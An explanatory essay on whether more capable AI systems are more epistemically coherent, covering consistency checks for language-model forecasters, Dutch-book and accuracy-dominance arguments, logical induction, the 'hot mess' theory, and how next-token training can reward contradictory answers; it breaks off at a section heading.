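# Does greater capability make AI systems epistemically coherent?

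## What epistemic coherence is and how it is tested

Epistemic coherence is agreement among a system's own answers or degrees of belief. It is judged by logic and probability theory, regardless of whether the beliefs are true. For example, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain is incoherent whatever the weather does. For AI systems, the open question is how coherence relates to capability, meaning how well a system performs across tasks, which researchers usually measure with benchmarks or approximate by model size. Systems may need coherent beliefs to become very capable, or strong systems may be able to go on contradicting themselves as long as the contradictions do little harm to their performance. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, call the matter disputed, with published measurements supporting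 both views.

The question matters in practice when people can no longer judge a system's answers one at a time. An amateur can see that a chess program has won a game but not whether it evaluated a single position correctly, and nobody can check a forecast for 2035 before then. People can still notice when two answers conflict, and Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) built a testing method on this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. In one of their examples, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since no team can win the tournament without doing so. A reader who knows nothing about Argentina's squad can see that answers of 50% and 40% conflict. If stronger systems produce fewer conflicts of this kind, people will want to know whether they also make fewer errors.

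### Coherence and its neighbours

Logical coherence concerns beliefs that a system either holds or rejects. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give the simplest violation: believing both that Paris is in France and that it is not. A system with both beliefs has to give one up, but logic alone does not determine which.

Most beliefs are held with less than complete certainty. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a degree of belief or a credence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*). A system is probabilistically coherent if its credences obey the laws of probability. If its credence in a claim is 0.8, for example, its credence in the negation has to be 0.2. Coherence also depends on what sentences mean, as well as on formal logic. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (LLMs are large language models,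 the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same arrangement. A coherent system should believe both equally strongly.

A system is stable under repetition if it gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. Instability is often a sign of incoherence, but not always. Graham and colleagues count two answers as incompatible only if no single agent could sincerely stand behind both. They note that answers can vary without being incompatible because the question is ambiguous and the system reads it differently on different attempts, or because the system is indifferent between the options. In experiments by Mazeika and colleagues, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and a model would pick a given country only some of the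 time. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so some of the earlier variation may have come from forcing a choice on a model that had no preference. Graham and colleagues trace another use of "incoherence" to Hägele and colleagues (2026), where it means the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts. The term "error-incoherence" distinguishes this quantity from contradiction among answers.

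Coherence depends on how a system's answers fit with each other, while accuracy and calibration depend on how they compare with the world. An answer is more accurate the closer it is to the truth or, for a forecast, to the probability that the evidence supports. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts. For example, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% probability happen.

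Finally, coherence of goals concerns what a system prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has incoherent preferences, even if none of their beliefs contradict each other. Choices depend on both beliefs and preferences, so testers have to separate the two. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models the records of patients who might have chronic kidney disease. They asked for the probability of disease and whether to test the patient, varying what they told the model about how bad each kind of mistake was. If a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, the model should test whenever the probability exceeds one third. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. A model that puts the probability at 40% should therefore test in the first case but not in the second, even though its belief is the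 same in both.

### The P-and-Q framework

Fluri and colleagues state their method in general terms. Take a model f and some inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, each with a true answer that nobody needs to know. Suppose people can verify that whenever the inputs stand in a relation P, the true answers must stand in a relation Q. The model is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

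In the football case, P is the relation "the first event cannot happen without the second", and Q is "the first probability is no larger than the second". A consistency check is a set of questions linked by a relation like P, so their answers must satisfy a condition like Q. "Violation" can mean either a set of answers that fails the check or the size of the failure.

If a model's answers violate Q, at least one of them must be wrong, because the true answers satisfy Q. The violation does not show which one. If a model assigns 50% to the trophy and 40% to the group stage, the first number may be too high, the second too low, or both may be wrong in some other way. Although a single violation proves a model inconsistent, passing any finite number of checks does not prove it consistent in general, and Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no bugs does not mean there are none.

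The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer, so the method works even on questions nobody can answer. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd. Nobody knows which, but it is one or the other, so a system's credences in "even" and "odd" must sum to 1 to be coherent.

Coherence can also be tested with answers that aren't probabilities. Fluri and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail, then asked again with the records made better or worse. People can disagree about whether a given suspect deserves bail, but there is much less room to argue that a worse record should help. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one.

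For forecasts, five checks do most of the work. In the table Pr stands for probability, to keep it apart from the relation P.

| Check | Relation between the questions (P) | Relation the answers must satisfy (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | One asks whether A will happen, the other whether A will fail to happen | Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | Both describe the same event in different words | Pr(A) = Pr(A in other words) |
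| Monotonicity | They concern a quantity that can move only one way over time, or event A implies event B | The forecasts never move the other way; Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) |
| Bayes' rule | They concern A, B, A given B, and B given A | Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B given A) × Pr(A) |
| Total probability | They concern X, each possible state z of some other fact, and X given each z | Pr(X) = the sum, over all z, of Pr(z) × Pr(X given z) |

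Fluri and colleagues test monotonicity by asking about quantities that can change in only one direction. For example, the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest cannot fall from one year to the next, and the men's 100-metre record time cannot rise. Another test uses Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), because both products are the probability that A and B both happen. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5 for B, 0.6 for A given B, 0.4 for A, and 0.5 for B given A. These answers are inconsistent because the first two imply a 0.30 probability that both happen, while the last two imply 0.20.

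The check on total probability is the most demanding of the five, because it compares a model's direct answer with one that the tester calculates from the model's other answers. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applies it to facts that a model has to infer. In one set of questions, sources with known track records report on a claim, and the model has to infer whether one of the sources is careful or careless. Suppose the model gives a 0.7 probability that the source is careful, and a probability that the claim is true of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. These answers imply that the claim has a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75 probability of being true. If the model says 0.6 when asked about the claim directly, its answers are inconsistent.

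The size of a violation depends on how it is measured. Fluri and colleagues mostly used plain differences, so on the negation check, two answers that sum to 1.1 instead of 1 score 0.1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, object that answers of 0.5 and 0.6 then score the same as answers of 0.89 and 0.01. This is a good objection, because the second pair implies odds against the unlikely outcome of about 8 to 1 and 99 to 1, a large difference to anyone insuring against it. Their own measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. For example, a forecaster who gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election is in effect willing to pay $1.20 for two tickets, at most one of which will pay out $1. Potash uses log-odds, a scale on which moving from 1% to 2% counts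 as much as moving from 33% to 50%.

### Two hard cases

A person can believe a false theory and believe it consistently. Bertrand Russell's example, retold in The Philosophers' Magazine, is the proposition that Bishop Stubbs was hanged. One can build a coherent story around it, though William Stubbs, Bishop of Oxford, died in his bed in 1901. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* notes that even "I am a coffee cup" coheres with a suitable set of other propositions. Russell was attacking the theory that truth consists in coherence. Defenders of that theory reply that the hanging could never be part of a properly coherent system, because only imagination would put it there. Whatever its merits in philosophy, this reply does not help a tester, because it depends on where a belief came from, and a consistency check compares answers without using that information.

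Someone who consistently believes a false theory is coherent but wrong, and will pass every coherence check. A shared error, which shifts related answers together, causes the same problem on a smaller scale. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.3 for some event, and a model assigns 0.6 to the event and 0.4 to its negation, both answers are off by 0.3 but still sum to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein found a related problem when looking for beliefs inside models. Coherence was too weak to identify a belief, partly because a model could track something other than truth, such as what most Westerners believe, and still satisfy the coherence conditions that researchers had tested.

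The other hard case is a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything. It passes the negation check, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and trivially passes the paraphrase check. Paleka and colleagues note that it also satisfies the law of total probability, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. It satisfies Bayes' rule too, since both sides equal 0.25. The forecaster is even perfectly calibrated on a list of questions that contains the negation of each, because exactly half of the answers will be yes.

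Asking about the parts of an event exposes a forecaster that always answers 0.5. Event A can happen with or without B, so Pr(A and B) and Pr(A and not B) must sum to Pr(A). The forecaster gives 0.5 for each part, which sums to 1, but only 0.5 for A. Similarly, exactly one of the four combinations of A and B must happen, so their probabilities should sum to 1, but the forecaster's sum to 2. A tester could easily miss this. Working through the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use shows that a constant 0.5 passes seven, including one on "A and B" that only sets upper and lower limits. It fails the three that break a compound event into exact pieces.

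Paleka and colleagues expect that passing a wide variety of checks is difficult without a consistent model of the world. That seems right, but the model need not match the actual world. A forecaster could treat A and B as tosses of two separate fair coins, giving each a probability of 0.5 and both together 0.25. For events with no logical connection, this forecaster would pass all ten checks while knowing nothing about elections, football or medicine. Passing still requires understanding how the questions relate to each other, which is a real ability.

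### How language models produce the answers

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gives high probability to the tokens that follow in a very large body of text. Hofweber and colleagues observe that this text, much of it from the internet, is full of contradictions, and that it is not obvious why a model that has learned it well should be coherent.

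Later stages of training change the target. Developers fine-tune the model on selected text, such as questions paired with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs or sequences of actions based on their results. With human feedback, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers use its scores to further adjust the first model's weights. Raters can reward truthfulness, among other things. Hofweber and colleagues argue that rewarding truthfulness is one way coherence becomes a standard that a model can fail to meet, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true.

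Software produces an answer by drawing one token at a time according to the model's probabilities and adding it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At temperature 1, which Smolin and Wilder used, the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. At temperature 0, it takes the most likely token, though Fluri and colleagues report that answers from OpenAI's models still varied somewhat.

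A model's context is the text available to it when it answers. Herrmann and Levinstein note that standard models keep no memory between runs, so what a model learns in one conversation stays there. Within-context coherence is agreement among statements in one conversation or chain of reasoning. Across-context coherence is agreement among answers from separate conversations. The two can differ greatly. A model that has just given an event a probability of 0.3 can get 0.7 for its negation by subtraction, so the pair of answers reveals little about what it would have said if asked about the negation alone. Potash therefore asks every question in a fresh conversation. A hidden fact with two possible states requires five questions: one about the event, two about the states, and two about the event given each state.

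The simplest way to measure a model's degree of belief is to ask it for a number. Hofweber and colleagues propose using the probabilities the model gives to assent and dissent after the question "Is it the case that p?" If all the ways of saying yes get 0.6 and all the ways of saying no get 0.2, with the rest going to evasions, the credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. They concede that this method would be misleading for a model that lies. Smolin and Wilder instead treat belief as a hidden quantity. They give a model 16 different requests about each case, infer one number from some of the responses, and test how well that number predicts the others. If no single number predicts them well, it is of little use to talk about the model's "belief" about the case. Consistency checks depend less on how belief is defined, since a pair of conflicting forecasts contains an error whether or not the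 model has beliefs.

Random sampling and question wording both make a failed check harder to interpret. Potash therefore asks a subset of the questions in three phrasings ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that", "Estimate the probability that") and computes the gap between the direct and the assembled answer for each. Gaps of +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 average to zero. This is rewording noise, which comes from phrasing or random sampling and shrinks when averaged over several askings. Gaps of +0.4, +0.3 and +0.2 average to 0.3, and a violation that remains after averaging is persistent incoherence. Even a coherent model's three gaps seldom cancel exactly, so Potash pools many questions and subtracts the noise that would remain by chance.

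The paraphrase check fits this scheme awkwardly because it measures the variation that averaging removes. It still detects more than random variation. When Fluri and colleagues asked their models identical questions four times, randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations, which leaves the wording as the main source.

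## Arguments that capable reasoners must be coherent

A failed consistency check proves that a system has made at least one error, so it is natural to expect systems that make fewer errors to fail fewer checks. Three arguments could give this expectation stronger support. They are based on accuracy, the disadvantages of incoherence, and the computation a system can devote to its own beliefs.

### Accuracy leaves little room for contradiction

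The simplest argument is that capable systems give answers close to the right ones, and the right answers are coherent. Answers close to a coherent set cannot be far from coherent themselves, so capable systems must be nearly coherent.

For the negation check, a few lines of algebra make "close" exact. Suppose the evidence supports a probability p for event A, and therefore 1 − p for its negation. A system answers a when asked about A and b when asked about not-A. The amount by which its answers miss a total of 1 is

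a + b − 1 = (a − p) + (b − (1 − p)).

The two brackets on the right are the errors of the two answers. Errors in the same direction add up and errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so

|a + b − 1| ≤ |a − p| + |b − (1 − p)|.

A negation violation is therefore at most the sum of the two answers' errors. If each answer is within 0.05 of the right probability, the two must sum to between 0.9 and 1.1. A violation of 0.3 means that at least one answer is off by 0.15 or more. The same reasoning applies to other checks that add up probabilities, but the bound gets looser as the number of questions grows. In an election with ten candidates, errors of 0.03 per candidate allow the answers to sum to as much as 1.3.

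The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on how accurate capable systems are, and on which questions. Benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on questions whose answers people already know, but consistency checks are most useful when the answers are unknown. A system that answers medical exam questions almost perfectly may still make large errors in forecasts for 2035, and the bound would then allow equally large coherence violations.

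A good forecasting record only partly closes this gap, because it compares answers with outcomes. Someone who gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each for a fair coin is off by 0.5 on each answer once the coin has landed. With errors that large, the bound allows the sum of the two probabilities to be wrong by as much as 1, even though this forecaster is perfectly coherent and nobody could have done better. A tight bound requires comparing the answers with the probabilities that the evidence supported, which nobody can observe for most real events.

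A low average error can also hide severe incoherence in a few answers. Suppose a system gives probabilities for 1,000 pairs of questions, each pair asking about an event and its negation, with an average error of 0.01 per answer. Its errors total 20, which is enough for it to be certain of both the event and its negation in 20 pairs if every other answer is exactly right. In general, the share of pairs whose probabilities sum to a number at least v away from 1 cannot exceed twice the average error divided by v. For v = 0.5, that is at most 4%, or 40 pairs. A few such failures would barely move a benchmark score, but a tester looking for the worst cases might find them.

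A system can even become less coherent as it becomes more accurate. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.9 for some event. A weak system that answers 0.5 to everything has a total error of 0.8 on the event and its negation, but no violation, because its answers sum to 1. A stronger system that answers 0.9 for the event and 0.3 for its negation has a total error of only 0.2, but its answers sum to 1.2, a violation of 0.2. Violations must eventually shrink if errors keep shrinking towards zero, but this tells us much less about systems that still make substantial errors than about those with almost none. Small violations also don't guarantee small errors, since shared errors can leave wrong answers perfectly consistent with each other.

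### Losing bets and better forecasts

According to the argument from accuracy, coherence is a by-product of getting things right. Another argument is that incoherence is harmful in itself, which would give a system, or the people training it, a reason to remove it.

The older version concerns betting. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) credits it to Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937), who used it to support probability theory. The argument has three premises. The first is that someone with a credence of 0.4 in an event finds $40 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. The second is that someone who finds each of several bets fair will accept all of them together. The third is that a rational person would not accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Such a set is called a Dutch book, and if someone's credences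 are incoherent, one can always be made from bets they find fair.

A bettor who knows nothing about football can make a guaranteed profit from the model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. The bettor sells the model a ticket that pays $100 if Argentina win the World Cup, for $50, and buys from it a ticket that pays $100 if they survive the group stage, for $40. The bettor is now $10 ahead. If Argentina win the World Cup, both tickets pay out and the payments cancel. If they go out in the group stage, neither ticket pays. If they survive the group stage and lose later, only the bettor's ticket pays, and the model owes the bettor another $100. The model therefore loses at least $10 whatever happens.

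One objection is that nobody may offer the bets. A chatbot doesn't have to trade at the probabilities it states, and a person who saw this pair of bets coming would decline them. One reply is that acting on a belief is already a kind of bet. Suppose a purchasing system gives a shipment a 0.6 chance of arriving late, so it pays for a backup supplier. Asked separately, it gives the same shipment a 0.6 chance of arriving on time, so it hires a crew to unload it. If each expense is worth its price only when the event it prepares for is more likely than not, no coherent credence could justify paying for both. This reply works for systems that act on both beliefs, but it is weaker when the contradictory answers never affect the same decision. Without an opponent looking for them, many contradictions may never lead to a loss.

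The newer version of the argument is based on accuracy instead of bets. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to A and 0.6 to not-A, and we score each answer by its squared distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether A is true or false. Answers of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases, which is closer to the truth. The forecaster could therefore have known, without learning anything about A, that a better pair of answers was available. Philosophers call this accuracy dominance.

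The football forecasts have the same defect. Moving both answers to 0.45 lowers the squared error in every possible outcome:

| Outcome for Argentina | Model's loss on the two bets | Squared error of 0.50 and 0.40 | Squared error of 0.45 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the trophy | $10 | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Survive the group, lose later | $110 | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Go out in the group stage | $10 | 0.410 | 0.405 |

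De Finetti began this line of work, and the philosopher James Joyce took it up in 1998. Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved a general version in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score from stating the probability they believe. Squared error is proper, so a forecaster who believes 0.6 expects a smaller penalty from saying 0.6 (0.24) than from saying 0.65 (0.2425). Plain distance from the truth is not proper, because the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.48 from saying 0.6 but only 0.47 from exaggerating to 0.65. Predd and colleagues showed that under any continuous proper rule that adds up the scores of individual forecasts, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens, and no coherent set has such an alternative. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions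 for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to rules that do not simply add up separate scores.

The reason is geometric. The two answers can be plotted as a point in a square, with the answer about A on the horizontal axis and the answer about not-A on the vertical axis. A perfect forecast is at the bottom-right corner if A is true and at the top-left corner if A is false. Coherent forecasts lie on the diagonal between these corners, and moving any other point perpendicularly onto the diagonal brings it closer to both. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared error falls by half the square of the violation, whether A is true or false. For the forecaster who answered 0.6 twice, the violation is 0.2, so the squared error falls by 0.02.

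This formula also shows how weak the incentive can be. A violation of 0.02 adds only 0.0002 to the squared error, a hundredth of what a violation of 0.2 adds. Training a system purely for accuracy on this score would put real pressure on it to remove gross contradictions but almost none to remove slight ones.

An incoherent forecast scores worse than some coherent forecast, but it may score better than many other coherent ones, so a system still has to find a better replacement. If A is true, a system that assigns 0.9 to A and 0.2 to not-A has a squared error of 0.05, whereas assigning 0.5 to each is coherent but has an error of 0.50. Lowering the 0.9 to 0.8 also makes the pair coherent, but it raises the error to 0.08.

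A single pair of answers is easy to fix, since splitting the difference gives 0.85 and 0.15, which is guaranteed to score better. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which any set of credences has exactly one nearest coherent set. By the theorem of Predd and colleagues, moving to that set improves the score whichever of the claims are true, if the measure of distance suits the scoring rule. To find the set, however, a system has to know which combinations of its claims could be true together. This is obvious for an event and its negation, but with thousands of claims about medicine or politics, working it out may be the hardest part.

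### More computation, fewer contradictions

Perhaps a more capable system can find and repair more of its contradictions. Contradictions remain in a reasoner's beliefs because it has not noticed them. Noticing them takes computation, and more capable systems often have more of it. Since a system benefits from repairing the contradictions it finds, fewer should remain as capability grows.

But probability theory ignores the time that reasoning takes. If one claim implies another, a coherent reasoner must give the implied claim at least as high a probability. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a fact of mathematics, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent reasoner would therefore have to be logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows every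 logical consequence of its beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

Avoiding every Dutch book requires omniscience too. Suppose a reasoner hasn't calculated a digit and gives each of the ten possible values a probability of 10%, while someone else has calculated that the digit is 7. That person can pay the reasoner 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7, and is certain to profit. No physical system knows all of mathematics, so no amount of computation can make one fully coherent.

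Consistency checks require much less than omniscience. The reasoner's probabilities for the ten possible digits sum to 1, so a tester would have to calculate the digit to find anything wrong with them. Checks such as negation and paraphrase use only relations that people can recognise, and a system could pass all of them without knowing most of mathematics. The omniscience problem rules out perfect coherence, but the violations that testers can find could still fall steadily.

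A more practical difficulty is the amount of computation needed to search for contradictions. Consider three claims in a detective story: the butler or the cook did it, the butler did not do it, and the cook did not do it. Any two can be true together, but not all three, so a system that compares its beliefs two at a time will miss the conflict. To be sure of catching every conflict by brute force, it would have to check every combination of true and false, and thirty claims have more than a billion combinations.

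Computer scientists call the general problem probabilistic satisfiability. Given a list of logical statements with a probability for each, the task is to determine whether any single probability distribution fits them all. When every probability is 1, this is the ordinary satisfiability problem of whether all the statements can be true together. Nobody has found a method that solves the ordinary problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The general problem is at least as hard, because it includes the ordinary one as a special case. Many real cases are much easier than the worst ones, so a system could still find most of its contradictions, but extra computation may improve coherence less than one would expect.

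Capable systems also tend to have more beliefs to check. A thousand beliefs form about 500,000 pairs, and ten thousand form about 50 million. A system with ten times as many beliefs therefore needs about a hundred times as many comparisons, even if it checks only pairs.

Garrabrant and colleagues looked for a standard of coherence that a reasoner with limited computation could meet. Their logical induction criterion allows others to win some sure bets against the reasoner, as long as no efficient betting strategy can win an unlimited amount.

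Logical induction works like a stock market. On each day n, the reasoner posts prices for logical sentences, and a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. The prices are the reasoner's probabilities. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process produces theorems. The traders are programs, and the time each takes to choose its trades for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible winnings do not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the proof appears, and then gains 50 cents a day without end.

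A reasoner that no such trader can exploit is called a logical inductor, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can be one. Each day, their program combines a growing list of traders into a single trading firm, giving each trader a limited budget. It then searches for prices at which the firm's trades on day n can earn at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. The firm's total winnings therefore stay below $1, so no trader can make an unlimited profit.

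Traders could profit endlessly from a lasting contradiction between prices, so the prices must become consistent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence approaches a limit and that the limiting prices are coherent probabilities. The limit is 1 for provable sentences and 0 for refutable ones, and the probability that one of two incompatible sentences is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

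Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner could satisfy it while being certain of two incompatible claims until the day it could check them. They also prove a stronger result about finite times. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes a very long time to run. For each input n, exactly one of three claims about the output is true. Once n is large enough, the probabilities that a logical inductor assigns to these claims on day n sum to nearly 1, even if the program needs another million days to finish. The probabilities therefore reflect how the claims are related before the inductor can determine which one is true. The result also holds for other linear relations that a program can list efficiently.

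However, the theorem doesn't specify which day is "large enough", so it allows a violation of any size on any particular day. Exploitation requires unlimited winnings, so a reasoner can post absurd prices for any finite number of days and still meet the criterion. There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can take any provable sentence and a margin of error and return a day after which the sentence's price will stay within that margin of 1. Such a program could be used to determine whether any given sentence has a proof, which is known to be impossible. They describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

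Logical induction shows that a reasoner with limited computation can become more coherent over time. But its coherence comes from the traders, which together try every efficient strategy for profiting from a contradiction. A system with more computation but nothing that does the same job could keep contradicting itself.

### The "hot mess" argument

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argues instead that smarter entities tend to be less coherent in their goals. Many fears about advanced AI assume that a superintelligent system would relentlessly pursue one objective. He doubts this because humans, seemingly the smartest creatures on the planet, are "total hot messes" who change their aims and sabotage themselves. He adds that when language models misbehave, they are almost never pursuing a clear alternative goal, and their behaviour depends on minor details of the prompt or on random sampling. More generally,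 he argues that pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more intelligent and thus more complex.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with the help of 14 acquaintances who had or were working towards PhDs and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Some of them listed 60 entities, including machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He did not tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, the entities that the first group judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent by the second.

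Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment and its results suggestive. His raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, which makes him suspicious of what the coherence question measured. He also considers whether clever behaviour might only look incoherent to observers who cannot follow it. For example, crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand fewer of the crows' actions.

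Readers on the forum LessWrong raised further problems with *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. One pointed out that the survey had found a relationship between people's ratings of intelligence and coherence, not between the qualities themselves. Another suspected that raters had taken "coherent" to mean "easy to describe", which would favour an oak tree over a rat. The same commenter thought the result for organisations could come from how they got onto the list. If organisations can become famous by being either clever or well coordinated, few famous ones will be neither, so the two qualities will appear opposed among them even if they are unrelated in general.

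The most important objection is that the question the coherence raters answered mixed two properties. It asked how well a single fixed utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is) explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) later replaced the raters with measurements of error-incoherence. In a discussion of a critique of that paper, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one commenter argued that the original survey's wording about utility functions and goals brings to mind something with one specific goal, so a thermostat rates as more coherent than Google. The wording about self-undermining behaviour concerns parts that work against each other, as when someone keeps making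 and abandoning the same commitment. An agent could have many complicated goals and still pursue them without undermining itself.

This objection seems right, and it limits what the survey can show about any one kind of coherence. It leaves open whether a very capable system could be effective while incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an entity's effective capability is roughly its raw capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If raw capability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effective capability still rises from 8 to 40. The commenter who criticised the survey's wording made a similar point. An agent with limited resources may gain more by pursuing its aims while somewhat incoherent than by making itself more coherent. A reader of the original essay argued instead that less coherent systems will lose out in training and in the marketplace,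 because developers select for the product of intelligence and coherence. Which view is right depends on how much incoherence reduces performance on the tasks that developers reward.

None of the survey's questions were about whether an entity's beliefs agree with each other, so applying the result to beliefs requires a further inference. That inference is plausible in one respect, because a system with more beliefs has more opportunities to contradict itself, while a thermostat that registers a single temperature has none. But the number of contradictions can rise while the rate of contradiction falls. Suppose a simple system has 100 beliefs and 1% of the pairs conflict, which makes about 50 contradictions. A system with 10,000 beliefs could have a conflict rate of 0.01%, one hundred times lower, and still hold about 5,000 contradictions. Consistency checks that put the same questions to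 both systems measure the rate, so the larger system could look far more coherent on them.

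## Whether training on next-word prediction penalizes contradictions between texts

An incoherent forecaster can always get a better score by switching to some coherent set of answers, but this result assumes that all the answers are scored against the same facts. Pretraining instead scores each of a language model's predictions against the next token of some text, and two texts can contradict each other.

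### What the loss measures

The score is called the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the training text has N tokens. Token xᵢ follows the context cᵢ, and the model gives it the probability q(xᵢ | cᵢ). The loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln q(xᵢ | cᵢ).

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to make this number small. Collecting the terms that share a context gives

L = Σ_c P(c) × [−Σₓ P(x | c) ln q(x | c)],

where P(c) is the share of positions in the text that have the context c, and P(x | c) is how often x comes next there. Each context has its own bracket, which contains only the model's probabilities in that context. No term compares an answer in one context with an answer in another. If a model's answers to a question and its negation sum to 1.2 in two separate texts, the formula adds no charge for the extra 0.2.

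Each bracket equals the entropy of the text in that context, which the model can't change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q matches P and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies of the training text in every context.

Those frequencies need not be coherent. For example, the answer to "Is this painting genuine?" might be yes 70% of the time in auction catalogues, while the answer to "Is this painting a fake?" is yes 50% of the time in critics' writing about the same painting. The best predictor gives "yes" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, which sum to 1.2 instead of 1. If the two contexts are equally common, the coherent pair with the lowest loss is 0.6 and 0.4, but its loss is still higher than that of the incoherent pair.

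| Question in the text | Texts that answer yes | Loss when the model matches the texts | Loss with the coherent pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it genuine? (catalogues) | 70% | 0.611 (answer 0.7) | 0.632 (answer 0.6) |
| Is it a fake? (critics) | 50% | 0.693 (answer 0.5) | 0.714 (answer 0.4) |

Becoming coherent raises the loss by about 0.02 nats in each context, which is equivalent to giving the actual next word about 2% less probability. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural.) The difference is small, but it means that training favors incoherence here.

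The theorem about incoherent forecasts does not apply to pretraining, even though the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule. The theorem assumes that one fact, whether the painting is genuine or fake, settles both answers. In pretraining, each answer is scored against its own text, and the training text can include both a catalogue that calls the painting genuine and a critic who calls it a fake. All four corners of the square used earlier to plot two answers are therefore possible outcomes, and moving a point inside the square cannot bring it closer to all four.

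If the same people had written both kinds of text and each was consistent, 70% would have called the painting genuine and 30% a fake, and the best predictor would have been coherent. The conflict arises because different people write in different contexts. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) formalizes this as a theorem. One author always asserts a claim and another always denies it, in equal amounts, and each writes 70% of their texts in their own favorite style and the rest in the other's. The best predictor then gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in the first author's favorite style and 0.3 in the second's. A trader can buy a ticket from the model that pays $1 if the claim is true, paying 30 cents in the second style, then sell it back for 70 cents in the first and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not help, because this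 model already predicts the text as well as possible.

Dragonevskiy considers the objection that the model is doing nothing irrational, since style is evidence about who is writing. He agrees that this is true within the training text. But a person who asks the finished model a question chooses the language and wording freely, so that choice is not evidence about the claim. The fault arises because predicting text and answering questions are different tasks. This seems correct, but the theorem describes a perfect predictor of pretraining text. Real models predict imperfectly, and later training changes what they are trained to produce.

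### Shared parameters and the reversal curse

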